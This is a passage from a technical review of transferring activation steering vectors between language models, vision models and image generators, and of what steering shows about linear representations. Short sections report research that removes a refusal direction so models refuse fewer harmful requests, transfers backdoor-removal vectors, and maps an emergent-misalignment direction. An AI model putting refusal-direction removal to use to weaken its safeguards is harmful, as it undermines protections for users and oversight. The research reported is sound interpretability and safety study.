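The map that takes the least compute to learn needs no text. It is fitted to unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors a language model uses to score each token at the output. Models in the same family usually share a vocabulary, so each token provides a pair of vectors, one from each model. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) fitted a matrix to 100,000 such pairs and used it to move steering vectors between models at the middle layers.

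They steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions, on the same seven behaviours that Paulo and colleagues had tested in Mamba. One of these is myopic reward, such as preferring a million dollars today to a billion in a year. In most cases, the 8B model responded to increasing steering strength much as it did with its own vector. Toxicity vectors also transferred between four sizes of GPT-2. Subtracting a transferred vector usually reduced toxic text about as much as subtracting the model's own. The comparisons include unsteered models but no random vectors.

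A map fitted to output vectors also works in the middle of the network. Lee, Weber and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream, which carries an added vector forward to the last layer, where the vector raises the scores of the tokens it resembles. The tokens closest to the 3B model's own myopia vector include "straightforward" and "simple". After the 8B model's vector is mapped, its closest tokens include "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate".

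Token vectors were arranged less similarly across the sizes of Gemma-2, and the researchers did not test steering on those models. Two other studies moved vectors between Gemma-2 2B and 9B with maps fitted to activations. Bello and colleagues fitted theirs on ten million tokens of text. In one example, a vector for dogs taken from the 2B model made the 9B model turn a passage about social change into one about dog-catchers and dog training.

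They also tested the multiple-choice behaviours that Tan and colleagues had used. For each behaviour and strength, they measured how strongly the 9B model preferred the desired answer to each question, first with its own vector and then with the transferred one. The two sets of preferences were highly correlated for most behaviours. The correlation is weaker evidence of successful transfer than it looks, because the same model answered the same questions both times. Questions on which the model already favours the desired answer will score high in both runs, even if neither vector has much effect.

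### Model stitching and the language of the reply

Chen and colleagues trained the small-to-large and large-to-small maps together, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not recover the original. They call the maps stitches because a text can pass through the early layers of one model and the late layers of the other. Stitching Gemma-2 2B into the 9B model gave a next-token prediction error of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone and 2.52 for the 2B model alone. The map therefore loses much of the information the larger model needs.

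Some steering vectors still work in the target model. Chen and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors between English and 20 other languages from parallel texts. For each language, they clamped the activation's component along the vector to its average value on text in that language. They then counted how many replies to 163 English prompts were in that language. They remeasured the average in the target model, so only the vector's direction came from the source model. The table shows the percentage of replies in the requested language for seven languages, and the average across all 20.

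| Language | 2B model, own vector | 2B model, vector from 9B | 9B model, own vector | 9B model, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

Transfer into the 2B model is easier to interpret. It worked almost perfectly for German, Spanish and French, but failed for Hungarian and Latvian, even though the 2B model's own vectors worked for both. The 9B model's own vectors scored below 10% for nine alphabetically consecutive languages, from French to Romanian. This pattern may be due to a fault in the run, so the French result is not reliable evidence that a transferred vector can beat the target model's own.

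Languages that are more common in web text transferred better. Chen and colleagues fitted the stitch to mostly English web pages, which included much more German than Latvian.

Vectors for format instructions transferred less well. The researchers computed them from chat versions of the two models at the last token of the prompt, just after the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. A transferred vector never did better than the target model's own, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally weak. Chen and colleagues suspect that the map could not handle the special tokens, which do not occur in web text. Some instructions also had only about ten pairs of examples, so their vectors were noisy even before transfer.

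*VERS* (2026) made the largest jump in size, moving a direction from Qwen3 1.7B into larger Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The experimenters tuned the strength separately for each model, and at every size tested the direction shortened the model's reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. They also passed whole activations from two larger models through the 1.7B model's tools for describing activations in words and rebuilding them from the description. The rebuilt activations kept 33% to 39% of the original variance, compared with 63% for the 1.7B model's own activations, so a single direction can transfer well even when much of the activation does not.

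### Shared dictionaries

Sparse-autoencoder features offer another possible link between models. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of several models at once. Each feature has one value but a separate direction in every model:

ĥ(A) = b(A) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(A)

ĥ(B) = b(B) + Σ fᵢ dᵢ(B)

To transfer feature i from Llama to Qwen, an experimenter would add dᵢ(Qwen) instead of dᵢ(Llama), with no map between the activation spaces. This works only if the feature is active in both models and has the same effect in each. Bello and colleagues say that crosscoders have mainly been used so far to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, which is easier than comparing models from two separate families.

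Separately trained dictionaries lack this link, because feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in the other. Bello and colleagues tried to predict the 16,384 feature directions of a Gemma-2 2B dictionary from those of a 9B dictionary, row by row. They considered the error of about 114 small and took it as support for a linear relation. But if every direction has length 1, as is usual, the whole dictionary has a norm of √16,384 = 128, and a fit from 3,584 unrelated columns would leave an error of about 113. The result therefore looks like what two dictionaries in unrelated orders would produce. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by transferring the dictionary itself through the stitch. In Gemma, the transferred dictionary left 42% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21% for the original.

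### Transfer between model families

In *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models*, Agarwal (2026) moved concept vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the transferred vectors had a win rate of 71.0% at the best strength for each pair, compared with 68.0% for the models' own vectors. This gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but with only five models the test could have missed a real difference.

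The baseline win rate was 65.7%, so the models' own vectors improved on it by only 2.3 percentage points. The effect to reproduce was so small that the similar win rates are weak evidence of faithful transfer.

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) used ridge maps to move a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. Syed compared it with random directions, perpendicular directions, and directions from the wrong layer or source, and required each of these controls to have less than half the real direction's effect. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the mapped direction changed behaviour, but random and perpendicular directions changed it about as much.

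Similar geometry across model families is easier to find than steering with a specific effect. In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) projected activations from five model families into a shared coordinate system and compared ten behavioural directions. The directions aligned closely across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. This makes transfer plausible, but two directions can align and still differ in the part that affects behaviour. The text and image emotion vectors showed the reverse.

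### The best probe and the best steering vector

Researchers often steer with a probe's direction, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban. Sadeghi and Becker asked whether the direction that detects a concept best also steers best, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared a whole range of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ describes how activations vary among examples of the same class. If the axes vary independently, this is the formula for class directions in diffusion models, with λ in place of the noise variance σ². At small λ, the direction avoids axes on which examples vary widely, and at very large λ it becomes the mean difference.

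A probe works better when it avoids high-variance axes, because they add noise to its scores. But a steering vector has to move the activation from where it lies without the concept to where it would lie with it, and part of that movement is along the high-variance axes.

The researchers scored probes by the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. They compared steering vectors at strengths that changed next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, so that no direction could do better just because it was applied more strongly. For truthfulness and sentiment in all three models, the best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference scored 0.60 to 0.89. Steering always worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. In a check of ten layers per model, this order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model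 and concept.

How well a probe direction steers compared with the mean difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect, and a direction between them had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference. That advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma when the researchers computed the directions from the same texts they later steered.

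They then moved both the probes and the mean differences between the models, using maps fitted to 12,800 neutral texts. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance of the target model's own probes. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own mean differences, and this share was lower than the probes' share in 11 of 12 cases.

The pattern was the same for a third concept, "unknown". Steering towards it makes a model admit more often that it doesn't know an answer. On questions where the models switched between wrong answers, their own vectors raised the rate of these admissions by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for random vectors. Transferred vectors achieved 30% to 79% of the gain from the models' own vectors, while transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their advantage.

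There is only limited evidence that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it. The probe scores are close to their maximum, which compresses the differences between them. On a scale without this ceiling, transferred probes kept 65% to 79%, and the gap between reading and changing a concept remained in 9 of the 12 cases. Each of the three models appears in several pairs, so the cases are not independent. Nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

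Their maps may also be part of the cause. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

### Text for fitting the map

Armstrong and colleagues tested how much the map's training text matters, across all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used two of their directions to read activations rather than to steer, one to pick the best answer to a multiple-choice question and the other to separate positive from negative reviews. Both are differences of means, as are the target model's own directions used for comparison, so mapping the two directions through M is appropriate even though they serve as probes.

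The researchers built a general map from 5,400 ordinary questions, then added unlabelled examples of the kind of text the direction operates on, either from the same dataset as the test or from other datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and ARC contains school science questions. The target models' own sentiment directions averaged 89.5% accuracy.

| Text used to fit the map | TruthfulQA, recovery | ARC, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
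|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 77% | 16% | 81.7% |
| With relevant text added | 98% | 88% | 89.6% |
| With similar text from other datasets | 82% | 73% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 15% | −66% | 57.5% |
| Random direction, no map | −6% | −150% | 52.2% |

The ARC result was poor even though the general questions included 600 from ARC. The correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer, but the general data contained only questions. The map therefore needs training text that has the right format as well as the right topic.

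Armstrong and colleagues steered only refusal. They added the refusal direction to make models refuse harmless requests, and removed it to make them refuse fewer harmful ones. Relevant text raised recovery from 54% to 102% when they added the direction and from 71% to 82% when they removed it, while random vectors recovered at most 1%. With that text included, the added direction transferred equally well within and between model families.

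The choice of training text matters because ridge regression shrinks a vector most along the axes where the source's activations vary least. Let sᵢ be the total squared variation of those activations along axis i in the training text, and let λ be the ridge penalty. If the axes vary independently, the map keeps a share sᵢ / (sᵢ + λ) of a vector's component along axis i. For v = (1, 1), s = (99, 1) and λ = 1, it keeps 0.99 of the first component and 0.5 of the second. If the activations never vary along an axis, the map deletes that component. Mathematics problems rarely differ in sentiment, so a map trained on them loses most of a sentiment vector.

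The coverage score c is the length of the part that the map keeps, divided by the length of the vector. In the example it is 0.78. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the two models' activations are linearly related apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected transferred vector and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models and the vector. With κ = 1 and c = 0.78, the angle is at most 38 degrees. The score needs no labels from the target. Its rank correlation with recovery was 0.71 for ARC, 0.68 for TruthfulQA and 0.45 for sentiment. For one fixed training text, however, it did not predict which pairs of models would transfer well.

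Low coverage would explain much of the uneven transfer in the other studies, including the poor results for rare languages and chat formats. It also accounts for an earlier result in *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), by Armstrong and two colleagues, where maps fitted to one subject area predicted activations in other areas worse than guessing the average. In the newer study, a map fitted to one area explained 48% of the variance in that area and also did worse than the average in others. A single map fitted to all nine areas explained 47%.

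### Layers, strength and the need for a map

Even with good coverage, transfer fails if the experimenter picks a layer where the target can't be steered. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) compared several ways of pairing layers, including equal depth, similarity of activations and a learned mixture of many layers. For some pairs of models, steering was strong with some methods and almost absent with others, and no method was best for every pair. In the largest Qwen model that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the model's own refusal vector had no effect at any strength halfway through the network, but a complete effect three quarters of the way through. Testing the target's own vector first would distinguish such a case from a failed map.

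Nonlinear maps transfer some steering vectors better than linear maps, but not all. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) reported successfully transferring vectors that remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. Bello and colleagues describe that work as relying mainly on a nonlinear map, with mixed or negative results from affine maps. But when Armstrong and colleagues replaced their linear map with a nonlinear one fitted to the same general questions, recovery on TruthfulQA fell from 77% to 74%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 82% to about 80%. ARC improved from 16% to 27%, still well below the 88% reached with relevant text. The largest gain was in removing refusals of harmful requests, where recovery rose from 71% to 88%, compared with 82% for the linear map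 fitted to relevant text.

Even a successful transfer may save little work. Fitting the map requires running many texts through the target model, while a mean-difference vector computed directly in the target often needs only a few dozen prompts. Transfer is more useful when labelled examples are scarce. When Armstrong and colleagues added ten unlabelled reviews to the map's training text, the transferred sentiment direction was 9 percentage points more accurate than one built in the target from ten labelled reviews. With 256 labelled reviews, the direction built in the target was about as good as the transferred one.

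## Rotating a language model's vectors into vision models and image generators

Zeng and colleagues steered images with text vectors in a single network that handled both text and images, so they did not need to map vectors from one network to another. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a rotation was enough to move word vectors from language models into separate networks: a vision-language model, an image generator, and image classifiers that had never processed text.

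The experiments used Jacobian-lens directions, each of which is the direction that most raises a particular word's score at the output. A classifier has no vocabulary, but its last layer scores each class with a fixed vector, so the same calculation gives a direction for each class at an earlier layer.

### Fitting on some words and testing on others

Let the rows of X be the source model's vectors for the fitting words, and the rows of Y the target's vectors for the same words, after subtracting each model's average vector. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation R that best turns the first set onto the second:

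YᵀX = UΣVᵀ

R = UVᵀ

The first line splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along separate axes (Σ) and a second rotation. Dropping Σ leaves R, a map that preserves lengths and angles. R may include a reflection, and if the models' activations differ in number of dimensions, it acts only on a subspace that fits into both. R is compared with a ridge map, which can also stretch and shear.

Suppose four words have the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the source, and (0, 3), (0, −3), (−1, 0) and (1, 0) in the target. The best rotation is a quarter turn, which sends a fifth word's vector from (1, 1) to (−1, 1). A linear map fitted without a penalty also reproduces the threefold stretch along one axis, so it sends the fifth word to (−1, 3), about 27 degrees from the rotation's result.

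Murphy and Brostow first tested 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. They fitted each map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others with different stems. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", so they compared the transferred vector's side effects on about 2,500 other words with those of the target model's own vector. In late layers, the correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for a linear map fitted with ridge regression. A rotation fitted on randomly mismatched words gave no positive correlation.

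At mid-depth, the rotation made the test word the most probable next word in 95.5% of cases, compared with 91.7% for the ridge map and 98.2% for the target's own vector. The Jacobian isn't essential between language models, since rotating ordinary activations gave a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.89 with a ridge map.

### Image patches before the projector

Qwen3-VL's image encoder outputs 576 patch vectors but has no vocabulary that links them to words. Murphy and Brostow found a direction for each word in the space of these vectors by tracing the word's score at the answer back through the language model and the projector to the patches.

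The researchers fitted rotations for four language models, three of them text-only, using 1,446 words, and tested 24 pairs made from 12 kinds of object. To turn a dog into an elephant, they rotated the difference between the two words' vectors and added it to the image patches. In one test, they placed two photographs of the old object side by side and steered only one half of the picture. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests with a rotated vector and 100% with a vector of its own. It did so in 90% of tests when that half was a real photograph of the new object, and in 0% when the rotation had been fitted on mismatched words.

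The table gives the main results for whole images and for the other receiving models. The last two rows show how much a class's score rose relative to the average score of the other classes, in natural-log units.

| Receiving model and measure | Rotation | Ridge map | Own vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL: names the new object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
| SDXL: draws the new object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
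| Image classifiers: rise in the class's score | 3.10 | 3.68 | 13.5 |
| Language models, with vectors from classifiers: rise in the class name's score | 3.11 | 3.66 | 15.7 |

In Qwen3-VL, the rotation and the ridge map were each used at their own best steering strength. The ridge map scored 85% at its best strength, compared with 72% for the rotation at that same strength.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether the vector makes the model say "elephant" whatever the picture shows, using images that did not contain the old object. The model named the new object in 38% of unrelated photographs, 26% of plain grey images and 32% of images whose values were all zero. The vector can therefore make the model name an object that isn't in the image, but it works far more often when the old object is present. It also changed answers to questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it had legs or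 wheels. Of the answers that should differ between the two objects, 74% matched the new one, compared with 6% without steering and 17% to 21% when the researchers wrote the new object's name in the prompt.

Another control used GloVe vectors, which are derived from counts of which words occur near each other in text. Rotating them into the patches produced the new object's name in 51% of tests. A Jacobian-lens rotation restricted to 300 dimensions, the same number GloVe vectors have, reached 74%. Word statistics therefore account for much of the effect, but not all of it.

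The success in Qwen3-VL may reflect its language model more than its vision. The directions at the patches start from that language model's word scores, and average patch activations had no detectable similarity to language-model activations before fitting. Ridge maps between the models' output vectors, which ignore the layers in between, reached 78%, compared with 84% for Jacobian-lens vectors. The paper's main text attributes similar results in the 4B and 8B versions to rotations, but according to its supplement they came from ridge maps.

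### Image generators steered through their text encoders

The image generator SDXL has two text encoders from CLIP models, and its U-Net generates images based on their outputs. Murphy and Brostow edited these outputs rather than the U-Net's own activations. They fitted maps from a language model's word directions to the outputs, using 6,980 prompts of the form "a photo of a" plus a word. They then shifted the outputs for one object towards those for another, leaving the outputs for "a photo of a" unchanged.

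This is close to changing the prompt after SDXL has encoded it. The test shows that a text-only model's word directions fit the text side of an image generator well enough to control the images it generates. It doesn't compare how two networks' activations affect their outputs, because the target vectors are ordinary activations of a text encoder.

On 60 pairs of objects, a vision network classified 55% of the images as showing the new object, compared with at most 0.2% for the controls. Rotated GloVe vectors reached 43% and rotated activations 51%, so the Jacobian adds little here. On another 229 kinds of object, the success rate fell to 26.3% for the rotation and 32.4% for the ridge map.

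Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, moved a mean-difference vector from a language model into the text encoders of newer image generators. They computed the vector from 1,000 pairs of harmless and unsafe prompts, such as a man lying on a city sidewalk and a bloodied corpse lying there. They fitted the maps between models on 27,000 harmless texts, so they needed no unsafe examples in the target model. The table shows the share of images that detectors flagged as unsafe, followed by the Fréchet inception distance on harmless captions, with Llama 3.1 8B as the source.

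| Vector | FLUX.1-schnell | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7%, 29.2 | 38.4%, 31.5 | 30.4%, 31.7 |
| Random | 28.1%, 31.8 | 22.2%, 42.1 | 17.1%, 45.8 |
| Target's own | 8.5%, 35.3 | 16.3%, 34.6 | 9.1%, 42.1 |
| Transferred by rotation | 3.8%, 34.4 | 8.7%, 43.1 | 0.2%, 73.5 |
| Transferred by ridge map | 11.0%, 35.5 | 17.1%, 33.9 | 10.5%, 42.2 |

The ridge map came close to the target's own vector on both measures in all three generators. The rotation removed more unsafe content than the target's own vector, but it also damaged harmless images more in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. Random vectors also reduced unsafe images in those two generators, so part of the rotation's advantage there may come from disrupting images. Poppi and colleagues gave all the transferred vectors for a generator and source the same length, so the difference between the maps comes from the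 vectors' direction.

They also steered the video generator Wan2.2. The share of videos flagged fell from about 75% to about 7%, but the 75% was measured while steering the model towards unsafe content, not on the unsteered model.

### Classifiers that never saw text

Qwen3-VL and SDXL's text encoders were trained partly on captioned images, so results from them don't establish whether vision and language representations align without such data. The 19 image classifiers, by contrast, learned only from photographs and class numbers. Murphy and Brostow fitted one rotation per direction for each pairing of a classifier with one of 23 language models. They used fewer than 600 class names and left out close relatives of the 120 test classes.

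All 437 pairings worked in both directions. Adding a language model's rotated vector to the image patches raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold relative to the others. On a log scale, this is only 23% of the effect of the vision model's own vector, and the figure for the reverse direction is 20%. Related classes shared about two-thirds of the rise, so a rotated vector for one breed of dog conveys "dog" better than it conveys the breed. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

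The rotation kept 84% to 85% of the ridge map's effect, but this is weak evidence that the two networks differ by a rotation. With so few words, the best ridge map from classifiers to language models has a heavy penalty. As the penalty grows, the ridge map approaches a scaled-down YᵀX, the matrix Procrustes uses to compute the rotation. The two methods then give similar results even if a better linear map exists.

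Rotations also worked between video classifiers, including one built only from convolutions. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 318 human actions, such as playing guitar, and it transferred the vectors for 80 other actions with 98% of the ridge map's effect. They compared how vectors are arranged in these classifiers and in language models, but didn't test steering between the two.

### Vision encoders without a semantic output layer

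DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without labels or captions. Murphy and Brostow trained linear classifiers on 14 of these encoders and compared the resulting class directions with those of language models. The directions scored 0.140 on a measure of shared nearest neighbours, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Directions from versions of the encoders with randomised blocks scored higher, at 0.174. The encoders' ordinary activations scored 0.215, so the encoders share some structure with language models, but this method doesn't recover it.

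CLIP-style image encoders fail for a different reason. Their directions agree with one another mainly because the text encoder supplies the word vectors at the output. Image encoders with random weights agreed about as well as trained ones.

Murphy and Brostow conclude that the network must be trained end to end towards a semantic output, such as words or classes. But in one of their own tests, rotations carried actions into and out of V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that learned without labels. Its developers froze it before training a small attention-based classifier on top. A classifier with several layers may therefore be enough, although this test involved other video models and no language models.

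### Normalisation and the missing step

The coordinates inside a network can be arbitrary. Multiplying every activation at a layer by an invertible matrix M and adjusting the later weights to undo it would leave the outputs the same but change each word's direction from v to (M⁻¹)ᵀv. If M stretched some axes more than others, it would also change the angles between words, so comparing those angles across models would mean little.

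Normalisation prevents this. Language models and most vision transformers rescale activations before each layer reads them. In the simplest version,

n(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates. Take the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and ignore the factor √d. Normalisation turns the third into (0.71, 0.71). If someone first doubles the first coordinate, the three become (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.89, 0.45). A linear map that keeps the first two in place must also leave the third where it is, so later weights can't undo the stretch. Murphy and Brostow prove that the only changes later weights can undo are rotations and reflections with uniform scaling, apart from a shift in some networks that doesn't affect the word directions.

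This makes the angles a real property of each network, but it doesn't explain why two networks should have similar angles, as Murphy and Brostow acknowledge. They also trained small classifiers without normalisation, and the rotation kept at least as large a share of the ridge map's effect as it did with normalisation. But the function they used in place of normalisation also rules out stretching, so the test can't settle the question.

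They show that two sets of word vectors differ only by a rotation and uniform scaling if and only if their tables of dot products are proportional. The models meet this condition only approximately. Between language models, much of the remaining difference is in scale along each model's own axes. Correcting for that raised the rotation's late-layer correlation from 0.72 to 0.77, almost equal to the ridge map's. To explain why the tables are approximately proportional, they conjecture that models trained on different views of one world learn the same relations between concepts.

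### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its critics

The conjecture comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Much of the evidence comes from comparing neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, the researchers found the ten most similar pictures in a vision model and the ten most similar captions in a language model, then counted the overlap. More capable language models overlapped more with vision models.

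In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even for unrelated data. Wider activations raise the score expected by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to pick the highest score. When they corrected for both using shuffled data, the correlation between language ability and one global similarity measure fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that different models represent the same items as neighbours but not at the same distances. Murphy and Brostow used a version of the global measure without the width bias and chose the layers for the classifier tests before seeing any steering results.

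Even the agreement between vision and language models on which items are neighbours may be coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between the two kinds of model among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. For pairs of models that handle the same kind of data, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighbourhood was instead set at 1% of all items, so that it grew with the collection, the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable. The two thus agree on broad categories but order the items within them differently. The classifier results fit this, since related classes shared most of the steering effect.

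In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) partly defend the link between language ability and agreement with vision. The correlation is 0.66 with detailed human-written captions, compared with 0.46 with the noisy Wikipedia captions of the original test. About 100 dimensions account for most of the agreement. Agreement exceeds 0.3 on the detailed captions, still well below the level of about 0.5 between models of the same modality.

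Neighbour counts are also too weak to establish the hypothesis. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks kinds of agreement by strength, with the claimed convergence at the top and neighbour overlap near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls for a more active, task-based test. Steering is such a test, because the transferred vector has to change what the other network does.

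The strongest objection uses the same mathematics as Murphy and Brostow. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) prove that no distance-preserving linear map can turn one set of vectors into another if their dot products differ. They found that the gap between image similarities and caption similarities is about three times the gap between two text models. They attribute this to pictures and captions containing different information, so larger models should not remove it. An exact rotation is therefore impossible for the models they studied, but an approximate one could still carry part of a vector's effect.

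Gideoni and colleagues also trained a vision-language model without image-text pairs for certain concepts, although its vision and language networks had each learned them. It named those concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. Murphy and Brostow left the word "elephant" out when fitting the rotation, but Qwen3-VL had already learned from captioned images. Their image classifiers had not been trained on captioned images, and in these the rotated vectors had less than a quarter of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors.

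## What steering results show about linear representation

Researchers often treat successful steering as evidence that a network stores a concept as a direction. On its own it is poor evidence, because one can steer almost any differentiable network a little. Let o(h) be an output, such as a word's score, as a function of the activation h. For a small edit,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + α (∇o · v)

where ∇o is the gradient, the list of derivatives of o with respect to each coordinate. Unless the gradient is zero, choosing v = ∇o raises the output, whatever the network has learned. If o = h₁h₂, for example, the gradient at h = (1, 2) is (2, 1), and a small step that way raises o. At h = (−1, −2) the same step lowers it. A direction always exists for one input, but here no single direction works for both.

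### What a successful edit has to pass

A steering vector is informative about linear representation only if it works across many inputs, keeps working at large strengths, works better than random vectors and leaves other behaviour mostly unchanged.

If a model represents a concept linearly, each unit of steering strength should change the log-odds of the related behaviour by the same amount, so the probability should level off as it nears 0% or 100%. For example, if each unit adds 1 to the log-odds, a probability of 50% rises to 73%, 88% and then 95%. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that behaviour changed roughly in proportion to steering strength between −1 and 1 and then levelled off, which is consistent with this pattern. The test is meaningful only at earlier layers, because at the last layer the network computes word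 scores by a dot product, so any vector, even a random one, changes the log-odds of two words in this way.

Side effects are harder to interpret. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that three independent concepts can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions. The best arrangement puts their lines 60 degrees apart, so moving an activation one unit along one line also moves it half a unit along each of the others. A network with more concepts than dimensions will therefore show some side effects even if every concept is a direction.

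The emotion vectors in vision-language models nearly passed all four tests. The same vector, scaled to half the length of a typical activation, worked across photographs, random vectors had almost no effect, and the predicted gender rarely changed. The word directions in Mamba passed fewer tests because they made the model output a new concept but seldom use it in reasoning.

### Edits found by optimisation

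How researchers find a steering vector also affects what its success shows. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make Alpaca-7B, a small language model, more truthful by editing the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads where probes best separated true answers from false ones. Mean-difference vectors worked much better at these heads than at 16 random ones, which seemed to show that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

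They then trained the edits directly on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. With trained edits, random heads were often as good as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched fine-tuning across the whole model. Of 24 heads picked at random, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component is necessary or the best place to edit.

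These experiments concern where a concept is stored, but the same caution applies to directions. Optimisation, like the gradient, can find a way to change the output almost anywhere. A mean-difference vector is computed from activations without regard to how later layers use them, so its success is more surprising and is better evidence of linear representation. In image generators, the fitted vectors that reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning are more effective than averaged ones but are weaker evidence of how the generator stores concepts.

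Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can't single out one steering vector at all. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. If v₀ is a direction that later layers ignore, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and the two vectors have the same effect for small edits. This fits the emotion vectors that had low cosine similarity but similar effects.

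The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to mean-difference vectors changed trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model, but a random direction usually has little effect. Two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 produced scores only 0.19 standard deviations apart, but even nearly opposite vectors would score alike if neither had much effect at the strengths tested. A direction that doesn't affect later layers for one prompt may also affect them for another, so testing a vector on more varied prompts narrows the set of equivalent vectors.

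### Why failed steering is also ambiguous

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defends linear representation by arguing that a concept can be linear even when its steering vector works badly. For instance, if every polite example in a dataset is also long, a steering vector computed as the mean difference combines politeness and length, though each may have its own direction.

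Several steering failures had causes other than non-linearity. A refusal vector worked in a Qwen model only at a later layer. In Stable Diffusion 2, the skip connections and the prompt probably masked the effect of bottleneck swaps. In object composition, averaged vectors missed most of the gain that fitted vectors of the same form recovered.

A steering failure counts against linearity only if researchers have searched thoroughly for linear structure and the same search succeeds in a control. Ideally, they also have an alternative explanation that works.

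### Onion representations

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) came close to meeting all three conditions. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of recurrent network, to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them. Networks with 48 to 1,024 units all reached at least 95% accuracy.

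The researchers first looked for a separate subspace for each position in the sequence. They trained a rotation of the memory state and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions, then swapped one position's coordinates between two sequences. An edit succeeded if the network repeated the sequence with exactly the intended symbols changed. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both searches failed in the two smallest networks.

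Inspecting the gates suggested another explanation. In the large networks, groups of memory units stopped accepting input at different times, so each position had its own units. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually together, so each new symbol entered the same units at a smaller scale. A toy version of this code, with x for a symbol's vector, is

h = x(first) + 0.4 x(second) + 0.16 x(third)

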